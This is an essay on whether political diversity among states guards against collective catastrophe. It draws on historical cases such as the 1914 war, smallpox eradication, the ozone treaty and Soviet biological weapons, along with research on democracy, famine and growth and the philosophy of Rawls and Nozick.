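The First World War began among states that had much in common. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia were all conservative empires, and had belonged to the same league of emperors until 1887. The German and Russian emperors exchanged telegrams signed "Willy" and "Nicky" in the days before their armies mobilized. Republican France's main ally was autocratic Russia. In *Comity, Rivalry, and the Real Drivers of War*, Eamonn Bellin (2025) uses 1914 to warn against attributing the tension between China and the United States to ideology alone, since a shift in power between a rising state and a ruling one can cause enough anxiety by itself.

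Haas points out that within weeks British leaders made the destruction of "Prussian militarism" a central aim of the war. He counts this as evidence that ideology matters, but the order of events also suggests that a war can create an ideological enemy. After the Russian monarchy fell in March 1917, President Woodrow Wilson could much more easily present the Allied cause as a fight for democracy.

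China and the Soviet Union went from friendship to armed conflict while both remained communist. Haas stresses how close they were in the 1950s, when Soviet aid to China was in some ways more generous than US aid to its own allies, partly because Stalin saw a Chinese revolution as a step towards worldwide socialism. But in March 1969 their soldiers fought over Zhenbao, an island in a border river. Their shared ideology gave them another thing to quarrel about, because communists believed there was one correct line and each party claimed to know it. Liberal democracies do not have to agree on a leading interpreter of liberalism. In 1979 China also invaded communist Vietnam.

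States with different political systems have often cooperated against a common enemy. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union defeated Germany together. Although neither the United States nor China had changed its political model, Richard Nixon, a firm anti-communist, visited Mao in 1972 because both men feared the Soviet Union more than each other.

### Trade and nuclear weapons as rival explanations

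Rich capitalist countries may avoid war because they have too much to lose and can settle disputes through markets. According to Democracy Action Lab's summary, Erik Gartzke argued in 2007 that development, open finance and shared commercial interests explain most of the peace that others had credited to democracy. *Causes of Peace*, a study of the years 1885 to 1992, found that trade reduces disputes, especially fatal ones. Yet Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Governments also tend to restrict trade with states they distrust, so some of trade's apparent effect may come from political similarity.

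Nuclear weapons better explain the largest exception to the idea that difference leads to war, which is that the Soviet Union and the United States never fought each other directly during the Cold War. Buzan thinks these weapons meant that great-power leaders could no longer rationally consider all-out war. The rivalry instead fed wars in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan, which killed millions of people. In 1999, India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons and elected governments. They fought for weeks in the mountains near Kargil, and roughly a thousand soldiers died, but neither side widened the war. Fear of escalation seems to have limited the fighting, which democracy had not prevented.

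If deterrence is what keeps unlike powers at peace, that peace does little to support the claim that political diversity insures against collective failure, because it depends on weapons that could ruin everyone if deterrence failed once.

### Smallpox

States also need to cooperate against dangers that none of them can stop alone. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. When the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up the campaign in 1967, the American Donald Henderson led it, and the United States paid for much of the work in West and Central Africa. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

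The superpowers could cooperate because neither had to reveal much to the other. Both had already eliminated smallpox at home, and each gained if travellers could no longer bring it back. The disease is also hard to hide, because it infects only humans and most patients have an unmistakable rash. The WHO sent international commissions to check countries that had gone two years without a case, rather than accept their governments' word. China, which had joined the organization only in the 1970s, let a commission visit in 1979.

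Some governments concealed smallpox outbreaks. Iran hid one that began in 1970, and the virus spread to Iraq and from there to Yugoslavia, where it infected 175 people in 1972. The Soviet Union never told the WHO about a 1971 outbreak that killed three people in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea. A former Soviet general later blamed the outbreak on a weapons test on a nearby island. The Soviet Union had proposed eradicating smallpox, but it was also preparing the virus as a weapon, which became more dangerous as other countries stopped vaccinating.

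### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had to suit both market and planned economies. Its negotiators let a country count factories already being built under its national plan, a clause written with the Soviet Union in mind. In the 1990s Russia admitted that it could not meet its deadline, and foreign donors helped pay for closing its factories. Every country has now joined.

Outsiders can check much of the compliance with the Montreal Protocol without entering anyone's territory, because the banned gases mix into the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which countries were supposed to stop producing by 2010, had been rising for several years. Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan picked up the gas on winds from eastern China, and researchers traced a large part of the increase to that region. The Chinese government then inspected factories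 and shut down illegal production, and global emissions soon fell.

No free press or opposition party had to expose the cheating. The case shows that a closed society can be a reliable partner when other countries can see its violations and stopping them requires little sacrifice, but it might not obey a treaty whose violations nobody could see.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began to sign in 1972, bans the development and possession of germ weapons but has no inspectors. The United States had announced in 1969 that it was ending its own programme. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then greatly enlarged its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that it founded in the early 1970s.

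Western governments were suspicious, especially after the anthrax deaths of 1979, but they learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected that year, recalled that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. This suspicion, which Haas's theory would lead us to expect between ideological enemies, gave the scientists an excuse to carry on.

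A treaty without inspectors restrains an open society more than a closed one, because an open society's employees, journalists and courts are more likely to expose a violation. As an invented example, suppose 30,000 people work on a secret programme and each has a one in 100,000 chance of exposing it in any year. The programme's chance of staying secret for 16 years is then less than 1%. If censorship, guarded borders and fear of prison reduce each person's chance of exposing it to a tenth of that, the programme's chance of staying secret rises to about 62%. The comparison shows why an open society's government hesitates to sign such a treaty with a closed one.

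Political systems do not fully explain the failure, however. South Africa, where the white minority chose the government in competitive elections, developed biological weapons in the 1980s although it had joined the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets. In 1987 the Soviet Union, still a one-party state, accepted American inspectors under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991.

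The Soviet-American missile treaty worked partly because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted it to, and partly because inspectors can count missiles. Biological weapons are harder to inspect for. A fermenter that produces vaccines can also produce anthrax, so even a cooperative government would find it hard to prove that it wasn't making weapons. Whether an agreement holds seems to depend more on how easily outsiders can detect cheating than on how similar the political systems are. Closed societies need stricter outside inspection because their own citizens cannot check whether the government is complying.

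### Deep pluralism

Buzan expects the coming world of several independent centres of power to be less ideological than the Cold War. Liberals and communists both claimed that their system was right for everyone, so the success of either threatened the other everywhere. He thinks universal claims are giving way to "cultural politics", in which people see political arrangements as belonging to particular civilizations. A government that defends one-party rule as suited to China is not claiming that Brazil should adopt it.

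If he is right, leaders will have less reason to convert their rivals or to fear subversion, and the mechanism Haas describes will weaken. Buzan expects a long cold war in the meantime, with powers adopting "bastion strategies" of relying on themselves and close allies for technology, resources and finance. He also sees a more hopeful possibility, in which governments accept one another's differences and form a concert of powers to deal with shared problems. He thinks steadily worsening climate change might push them towards cooperation, if it doesn't overwhelm them first. It might also lead one state to act alone, for example by spraying sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, with unpredictable effects on the others.

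This account is plausible but perhaps too hopeful about how far civilizations will limit themselves, since somebody has to decide where each one ends. Russia's leaders justified the invasion of Ukraine partly by claiming that Ukrainians and Russians are one people, which is a cultural claim rather than a universal ideology. A democratic Ukraine could also show Russians an attractive alternative to their own government, so the fear of subversion may remain.

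Recent cooperation does not divide neatly by type of government. In May 2025 a committee of the WHO's member states approved an agreement on preparing for pandemics by 124 votes to none, with China in favor. The 11 countries that abstained included Russia and Iran, but also Italy, Poland and Israel. The United States, which was leaving the organization, took no part. The hard part will be sharing samples of dangerous viruses and the vaccines that companies make from them, where the division is largely between richer and poorer countries.

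### Cause or label

Gartzke and Weisiger simulated what would happen if political systems were only labels that helped rival powers tell friends from enemies. The simulated states were identical except for a tag marking each as a democracy or an autocracy, which they used to decide whom to side with. When the share of democracies was within its historical range of 3% to 46%, conflict occurred in 0.57% of interactions between two democracies, 0.83% between two autocracies, and 3.7% between mixed pairs. This resembles the real ranking of conflict rates, although the tags had no effect on how any state governed itself. The statistics on similar and dissimilar pairs are therefore not enough to show that the content of an ideology matters.

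Haas has better evidence that it does. He finds that parties in the same country, at the same time, often see the same foreign state very differently. In Muslim-majority countries, for example, liberal reformers have tended to be less hostile to the United States than their domestic opponents, even when they disliked American policy. The balance of power is the same for all of them, so it cannot explain their disagreement. The late Cold War provides similar evidence. Western governments became much less afraid of the Soviet Union as Gorbachev allowed criticism and competitive elections, although it still had thousands of nuclear warheads. But the Soviet economy was also failing by then, so power and ideology were changing together.

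The evidence suggests that political differences contribute to conflict but seldom cause it on their own. States mostly quarrel over territory, security and influence, as states with similar systems did in 1914. Political differences then make each side more suspicious and can turn a limited dispute into a struggle over who governs. They are most dangerous when each side thinks its system should be adopted everywhere and has supporters in the other's country.

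If nine dangerous states each have a 1% chance of ruining everyone, a rough calculation with the formula for collective failure gives a total risk of 17.8% when they share one political model and 8.7% when they have three. Variety would lose this benefit if it raised each state's chance of ruining everyone from 1% to about 2.1%.

Suppose that three of the nine states are democracies and the other six are autocracies of two kinds. Of the 36 possible pairs, 18 are mixed, 15 are autocratic and three are democratic. By Bennett's figures, the average pair would have about 1.8 times the risk of conflict that it would have if all nine were democracies. If the chance of ruining everyone rose in proportion, the total risk with three models would be about 15% instead of 8.7%. Variety would still be better than a single democratic model, but it would lose most of its advantage. Compared with nine autocracies,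 the average risk of conflict would be only about 1.2 times as high, and variety would keep most of its advantage. The real increase is probably smaller in both cases, because a laboratory accident or a false radar warning can happen without any dispute. A false warning is more likely to start a war, however, between governments that already expect the worst of each other.

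## Whether a worse system is worth keeping as a hedge

The formula for collective failure gives every political model the same chance of a fatal flaw. Most people think some systems are much better than others. If they are right, political diversity means many people live under governments that are more likely to fail them.

Suppose model A has a 5% chance of failing, model B has a 20% chance, and the two fail independently. If some societies use A and others use B, the chance that all of them fail is the chance that both models fail, which is 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%.

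| Arrangement | Chance that every society fails | Expected share of people in a failed society |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone under A | 5% | 5% |
| Half under A, half under B | 1% | 12.5% |
| 95% under A, 5% under B | 1% | 5.75% |

Compared with A for all, dividing people equally between A and B cuts the chance of total failure by four fifths, but it makes the average person two and a half times as likely to end up in a failed society. The equal division is better only if total failure is more than 5.75 times as bad as losing half the people, so someone who thinks it is only twice as bad should prefer A for all.

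There are good reasons to think a worse system could be worth keeping as a hedge. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99% of people, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) cites a cautious estimate of 10,000 future people for every person alive today. But this reasoning applies only if total failure is permanent. China's dynasties collapsed several times, and each time the Chinese rebuilt without help from a better-governed neighbour. If everyone could recover like this, total failure might be little more than twice as bad as the failure of half.

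The last row of the table shows that the hedge can require a much smaller sacrifice. Five percent of the world's people is about 400 million, more than the population of the United States and probably enough to keep an industrial civilization going. However, if a collapse under B had more than about a one in five chance of bringing down A as well, total failure would be more likely than with A alone.

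### Famine and democracy

The example assumes that somebody knows which system is A. The best-known evidence that it is democracy comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a fairly free press. He thought governments can easily prevent famines if they try, and that elections, opposition parties and newspapers force them to try. India is his main example. Famines killed millions there under British rule, including in Bengal in 1943, and India has had none on that scale since independence.

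Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, questions the claim that democracy prevents famine, using the Indian state of Bihar, where harvests failed in 1966 and 1967. India depended on huge shipments of American wheat in those years, so elections and newspapers were not the only reason lives were saved. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, points out that Malawi had competing parties, a free press and a government that paid close attention to food supplies, and blames the famine largely on worsening relations with the foreign donors on whom the weak government depended. Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, argue that even an elected government can find it politically rational to do nothing about a famine, although they expect fewer deaths in democracies.

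These cases weaken Sen's claim without overturning it. Estimates of deaths in Malawi run from a few hundred to a few thousand, while the lowest estimate for China's famine of 1959–61 is 16.5 million. Famines on that scale have happened only where nobody could publicly contradict the government.

Democracy has done less well against ordinary hunger and disease, which rarely make headlines, than against famine. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that because India's normal death rate was higher than China's, it had more extra deaths every eight years than the whole Chinese famine caused. Communist China provided better basic health care but was much worse at noticing its own disasters. The two systems had different weaknesses, as the insurance claim requires, and many people in each country died because of them.

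### Growth under democracy and autocracy

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) follows 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 changes to democracy and 71 reversals. Countries often become democratic just after a slump, when some recovery would follow anyway, so the paper adjusts for each country's recent economic history. It finds that 25 years after becoming democratic, a country's income per person is about 20% higher than it would otherwise have been, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Two other methods give similar results, including one that uses the tendency of democracy to spread in regional waves.

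Other researchers have found smaller or opposite effects. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, let the effect differ between countries and found an average gain of about 10%. Iwasaki (2026), in *The Democracy–Growth Nexus Revisited*, combined 1,841 estimates from 98 studies and found a small positive link that varied widely. The Cato Institute's *Does Democracy Enhance Economic Growth?* summarizes research suggesting that powerful democracies helped other democracies by imposing sanctions on dictatorships. After accounting for those sanctions, the effect of democracy mostly became insignificant or negative. If that is right, part of democracy's advantage came from belonging to the stronger group of countries, and that part would disappear if every country became a democracy.

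Narita (2025), in *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*, estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy, roughly the gap between Mexico and Denmark, reduced growth by 2.2 percentage points a year from 2001 to 2019. To separate cause from correlation, Narita used historical influences on today's institutions, such as death rates among European colonists. These influences could have affected recent growth in other ways, which weakens the result. Narita also estimates that the same difference in democracy caused about 22 more excess deaths per 100,000 people during the Covid-19 pandemic, apparently in part because more democratic governments began with weaker and narrower containment measures.

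For the insurance claim, the spread of results matters at least as much as the average. In *Making Autocracy Work*, Besley and Kudamatsu (2007) compared the growth of 313 democratic and autocratic regimes that had lasted at least five years. Autocracies had more of both the very good and the very bad results. They made up 35 of the regimes in the top fifth, more than half, including regimes in China, Singapore and South Korea. Besley and Kudamatsu then checked whether each regime's growth could be explained by a poor starting point, recovery from a slump, or a country that grew quickly under every regime. Of the 35, 21 passed every check that applied to them.

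Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, found the same wider spread of economic outcomes among autocracies in data going back to 1789. *Democracy versus dictatorship?*, a study of medium-term growth, found that democracies do not always do better in booms but are likely to prevent large collapses. These findings make democracy the safer system to live under, but a group of autocracies is more likely than a group of democracies to include both a spectacular success and a disaster.

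Besley and Kudamatsu explain the difference by who can remove a bad leader. Every autocrat depends on insiders, such as generals or party officials. These insiders keep a bad leader if they would lose their positions when he fell, but they can demand results if their power doesn't depend on him. In their model, a democracy whose voters reward good policy does best, followed by an autocracy with secure insiders, a democracy in which people vote for their own group regardless of results, and an autocracy whose leader nobody can remove.

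More recent evidence fits this account. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, separated personalist autocracies, in which one person or a small elite holds power, from institutionalized ones, which have working parties, legislatures or other institutions. Average growth from 1961 to 2010 was 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.3% in institutionalized autocracies and 1.4% in personalist ones. The study classified autocracies in eight ways and found a significant growth penalty for autocracy in five of them, each time falling on the personalist regimes.

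Using data on about 170 countries, Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) estimate in *The Political U* that regimes halfway between democracy and autocracy have about 20% lower income per person than either full democracies or full autocracies, and that the loss is not just a cost of transition.

Much of the world's current political variety is therefore of the less promising kind. Electoral autocracies, which overlap heavily with the hybrid group, govern nearly half of the world's people. China is the most important institutionalized autocracy, but Blattman and colleagues note that Xi Jinping has been removing its institutional checks. A system that was a good hedge in 1990 may no longer be one, even if its name and constitution have hardly changed.

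None of these studies measures how a system would cope with a catastrophe that no country has faced. Growth is at best a rough sign of competence, so nobody knows whether the real figures are close to the 5% and 20% in the example. That uncertainty is a reason to hesitate before putting everyone under the system that looks best.

### Doubts about whether justice requires democracy

In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons use similar uncertainty to question whether justice requires democracy. They start from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the basic rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it or which generation they will belong to. Rawls thought these people would insist on an equal right to vote.

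Porter and Gibbons reply that these people would also want earlier generations to have guarded against extinction and permanent tyranny. These people would know that most voters have little reason to inform themselves or question their own beliefs, and that politicians think mainly about the next election. They would not know which system best handles distant, unlikely and complicated dangers. So they would have some reason to permit experiments with systems that drop the equal vote but keep every other liberty, such as one that gives more power to better-informed citizens or chooses its legislators by lot. Porter and Gibbons call this political experimentalism. They do not claim that democracy is worse than the alternatives, or that their argument outweighs every reason to require it.

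They compare the choice to betting on a series of horse races. A gambler has seen only one horse, which limped past with three legs in casts. The others might be in worse shape, but the gambler has reason to doubt that this one will win every race.

One objection is that democracies do better than existing alternatives. Porter and Gibbons answer that liberal institutions in general may be the reason, and that we can learn little from today's dictatorships about liberal systems nobody has tried. Another objection is that large groups can make good decisions even if their members know little. Condorcet showed that if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and all vote independently, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. With 1,001 voters, the majority is right about 74% of the time if each voter is right 51% of the time, but only about 26% of the time if each is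 right 49% of the time. Porter and Gibbons think that voters often fall below 50% on complicated questions, and that the danger of extinction is seldom on the ballot.

Reformers also hope to make democratic governments plan further ahead, for example with an ombudsman for future generations, more votes for young people or a chamber of randomly chosen citizens. Porter and Gibbons reply that people can care about the future and still know little about it. They add that giving young people more votes already abandons equal voting. They think randomly chosen chambers are the most promising reform, but suspect that screening out the least informed people might work better still.

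The argument is careful, but its conclusion is weak, because it is doubtful that any system always minimizes the risk. It also neglects the danger that citizens who give up an equal vote may have no peaceful way to get it back, so a trial meant to protect humanity from catastrophe could become a permanent mistake. A city or a small country could try such a system more safely than a great power. Porter and Gibbons also do not support keeping existing dictatorships as a hedge, since they would permit only systems that respect freedom of conscience and the other basic liberties.

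### Who may decide that others should bear the cost

In the example, the people under B face four times the risk so that humanity as a whole faces less. Most of those who benefit live elsewhere or have not yet been born. Doctors may not enrol patients in a dangerous trial without their consent, even if the results would later save many others. By the same reasoning, no outside government or philosopher has the right to keep people under a worse system as a backup.

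But declining to overthrow a bad government is different from helping it survive. Invasions kill people and seldom create democracies, so overthrowing B may lead to civil war instead of A. The value of variety adds a little to the case for restraint, but it does not justify arming a dictator against protesters or sending refugees back.

Rawls gave a different reason for tolerance in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He argued that liberal countries should accept undemocratic but "decent" peoples as equals. A decent people does not attack others, respects basic human rights, and consults the different groups within it before making decisions. His imaginary example, Kazanistan, reserves its highest offices for Muslims but lets other religions worship freely and takes their complaints seriously. He also required a decent society to let people emigrate and help them do so.

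Rawls favored tolerating Kazanistan, his imagined nonliberal society, because he thought a people that governs itself decently deserves respect and may reform itself in its own way, not because he valued it as insurance. Critics object that in his theory whole peoples agree to the terms, so the dissenters inside Kazanistan have no say in them. The objection is serious, but the right to emigrate partly answers it, and Rawls's conditions for toleration exclude many existing autocracies.

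In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick relied on individual consent. He argued that people differ so much that no single community could be best for all of them. Under his minimal state, people could join communities with strict rules that the state could never impose, as long as they could leave. He recognized that children are a problem because they have not chosen their community, and thought they should somehow learn what other ways of life exist.

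A right to leave makes variety much fairer, but it also threatens the hedge. If people under B knew that A was better and could move there, most would probably go, as many East Germans did before the Berlin Wall was built. Those who stayed would have chosen B, perhaps for their religion or their attachment to home. Going by the table, a small group of volunteers, if large enough to survive alone, would probably provide most of the insurance while far fewer people lived under the worse system. If B's government can keep its people only by imprisoning them, it has a much weaker claim to be tolerated.

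People can use their right to leave a country only if another country lets them in. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognizes everyone's right to leave any country, but no general right to enter another. People in rich countries who praise political variety while closing their borders are therefore asking others to bear its burdens. Leaving also costs money and separates people from their relatives, land and language, so a poor farmer who stays has not necessarily consented to the government.

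UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity* (2001) limits such arguments. Article 1 says that cultural diversity is as necessary for humankind as biodiversity is for nature, but Article 4 says that "no one may invoke cultural diversity to infringe upon human rights" guaranteed by international law. The declaration is not a binding treaty and is about cultures rather than political systems, but it clearly rules out defending torture or the persecution of minorities as part of humanity's variety. It is less clear whether it also rules out one-party government, because the main treaty that guarantees a vote in genuine elections does not bind every country. China signed that treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it.

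### How governments use the argument

Late in 2021 the Russian scholar Andrey Kortunov argued in the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, that a more diverse world withstands shocks better, just as a natural forest copes better with bad weather than a field planted with one crop. The Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank that the Russian state helped to found, also published the article. Kortunov was attacking the Summit for Democracy that President Joe Biden was about to hold. He thought that dividing the world into democracies and autocracies made it less stable, and that nations had "a right and even a duty to experiment" with their own paths.

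Kortunov is right that ideological camps make governments more afraid of one another. The United States also invited friendly governments with poor democratic records to the summit, which supports his complaint that it was partly about alliances. Variety can lower the risk of shared failure, but only if political systems respond differently to the same pressures, and he gives no reason to think that the Russian and Chinese systems would hold up where others failed.

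The argument also covers too little when governments use it. A state that values experiments abroad has the same reason to value them at home, where parties, regions and newspapers could try and criticize different things. In December 2021 a Russian court ordered the closure of Memorial, the country's best-known human rights organization. On 4 February 2022 China and Russia declared in a joint statement that there was no "one-size-fits-all" template for democracy. Twenty days later Russia invaded Ukraine, which had been developing a different political system next door. (Kortunov said publicly that the invasion had shocked him.)

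A bad motive does not make the insurance claim false. Western governments also have an interest in arguing the opposite, since a world of liberal democracies would contain more of their allies. But the claim is about the whole world, so it cannot justify keeping any particular ruler in power. If Russians replaced their government with a kind of democracy that nobody had tried, the world might become more politically diverse.

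### Variety above a minimum standard

A middle position accepts several political models but only those that meet a minimum standard. A reasonable standard might require a government to respect basic rights, let people leave, allow them to report failures, and accept inspection of anything that could cause a global catastrophe. Reporting and inspection also make variety more useful, because they help other countries learn from a failure and protect themselves against it. Outsiders could enforce the standard without invasion by refusing to help governments that fall below it.

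The differences that remain can still be large. Peter Hall and David Soskice's *Varieties of Capitalism* (2001) distinguishes two types of rich democracy. In liberal market economies, such as the United States and Britain, companies rely mostly on competition and contracts, and can hire and fire easily. In coordinated market economies, such as Germany and Japan, companies depend more on long-term relations with banks, unions and other companies. Hall and Soskice argued that the first type is better at radical inventions and the second at steady improvement. Mark Zachary Taylor found in 2004 that the evidence for this pattern depended heavily on the United States, so the two types may differ less than the theory suggests.

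Having two types of capitalism did not prevent a shared shock after the financial crisis of 2008, but it did lead to different responses. German output fell by more than 5% in 2009, about twice as much as American output, because Germany depended on exports. But unemployment roughly doubled to 10% in the United States and hardly rose in Germany, where the government paid part of the wages of people whose employers cut their hours instead of dismissing them. Other countries copied the German scheme during the Covid-19 pandemic.

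The amount of insurance depends on what the acceptable systems have in common. Suppose half the world lives under A and half under C, which also has a 5% chance of failing. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.25%, compared with 1% for A and B, and the expected share of people in a failed society stays at 5%. But if 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a flaw that A and C share, the chance that both fail rises to about 2.1%. A worse system without that flaw would then give more protection against total failure, though the people living under it would be much worse off.

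The United States and Germany share several possible flaws, including elections every few years, dependence on the same financial markets and voters who seldom think about rare disasters. Keeping both types of capitalism doesn't protect against these shared flaws. Countries could make their political systems more varied without anyone losing basic rights, for example by giving real power to assemblies of randomly chosen citizens. Ireland has used such assemblies to prepare referendums, including the one that legalized abortion in 2018, but no modern country has made one its main legislature.
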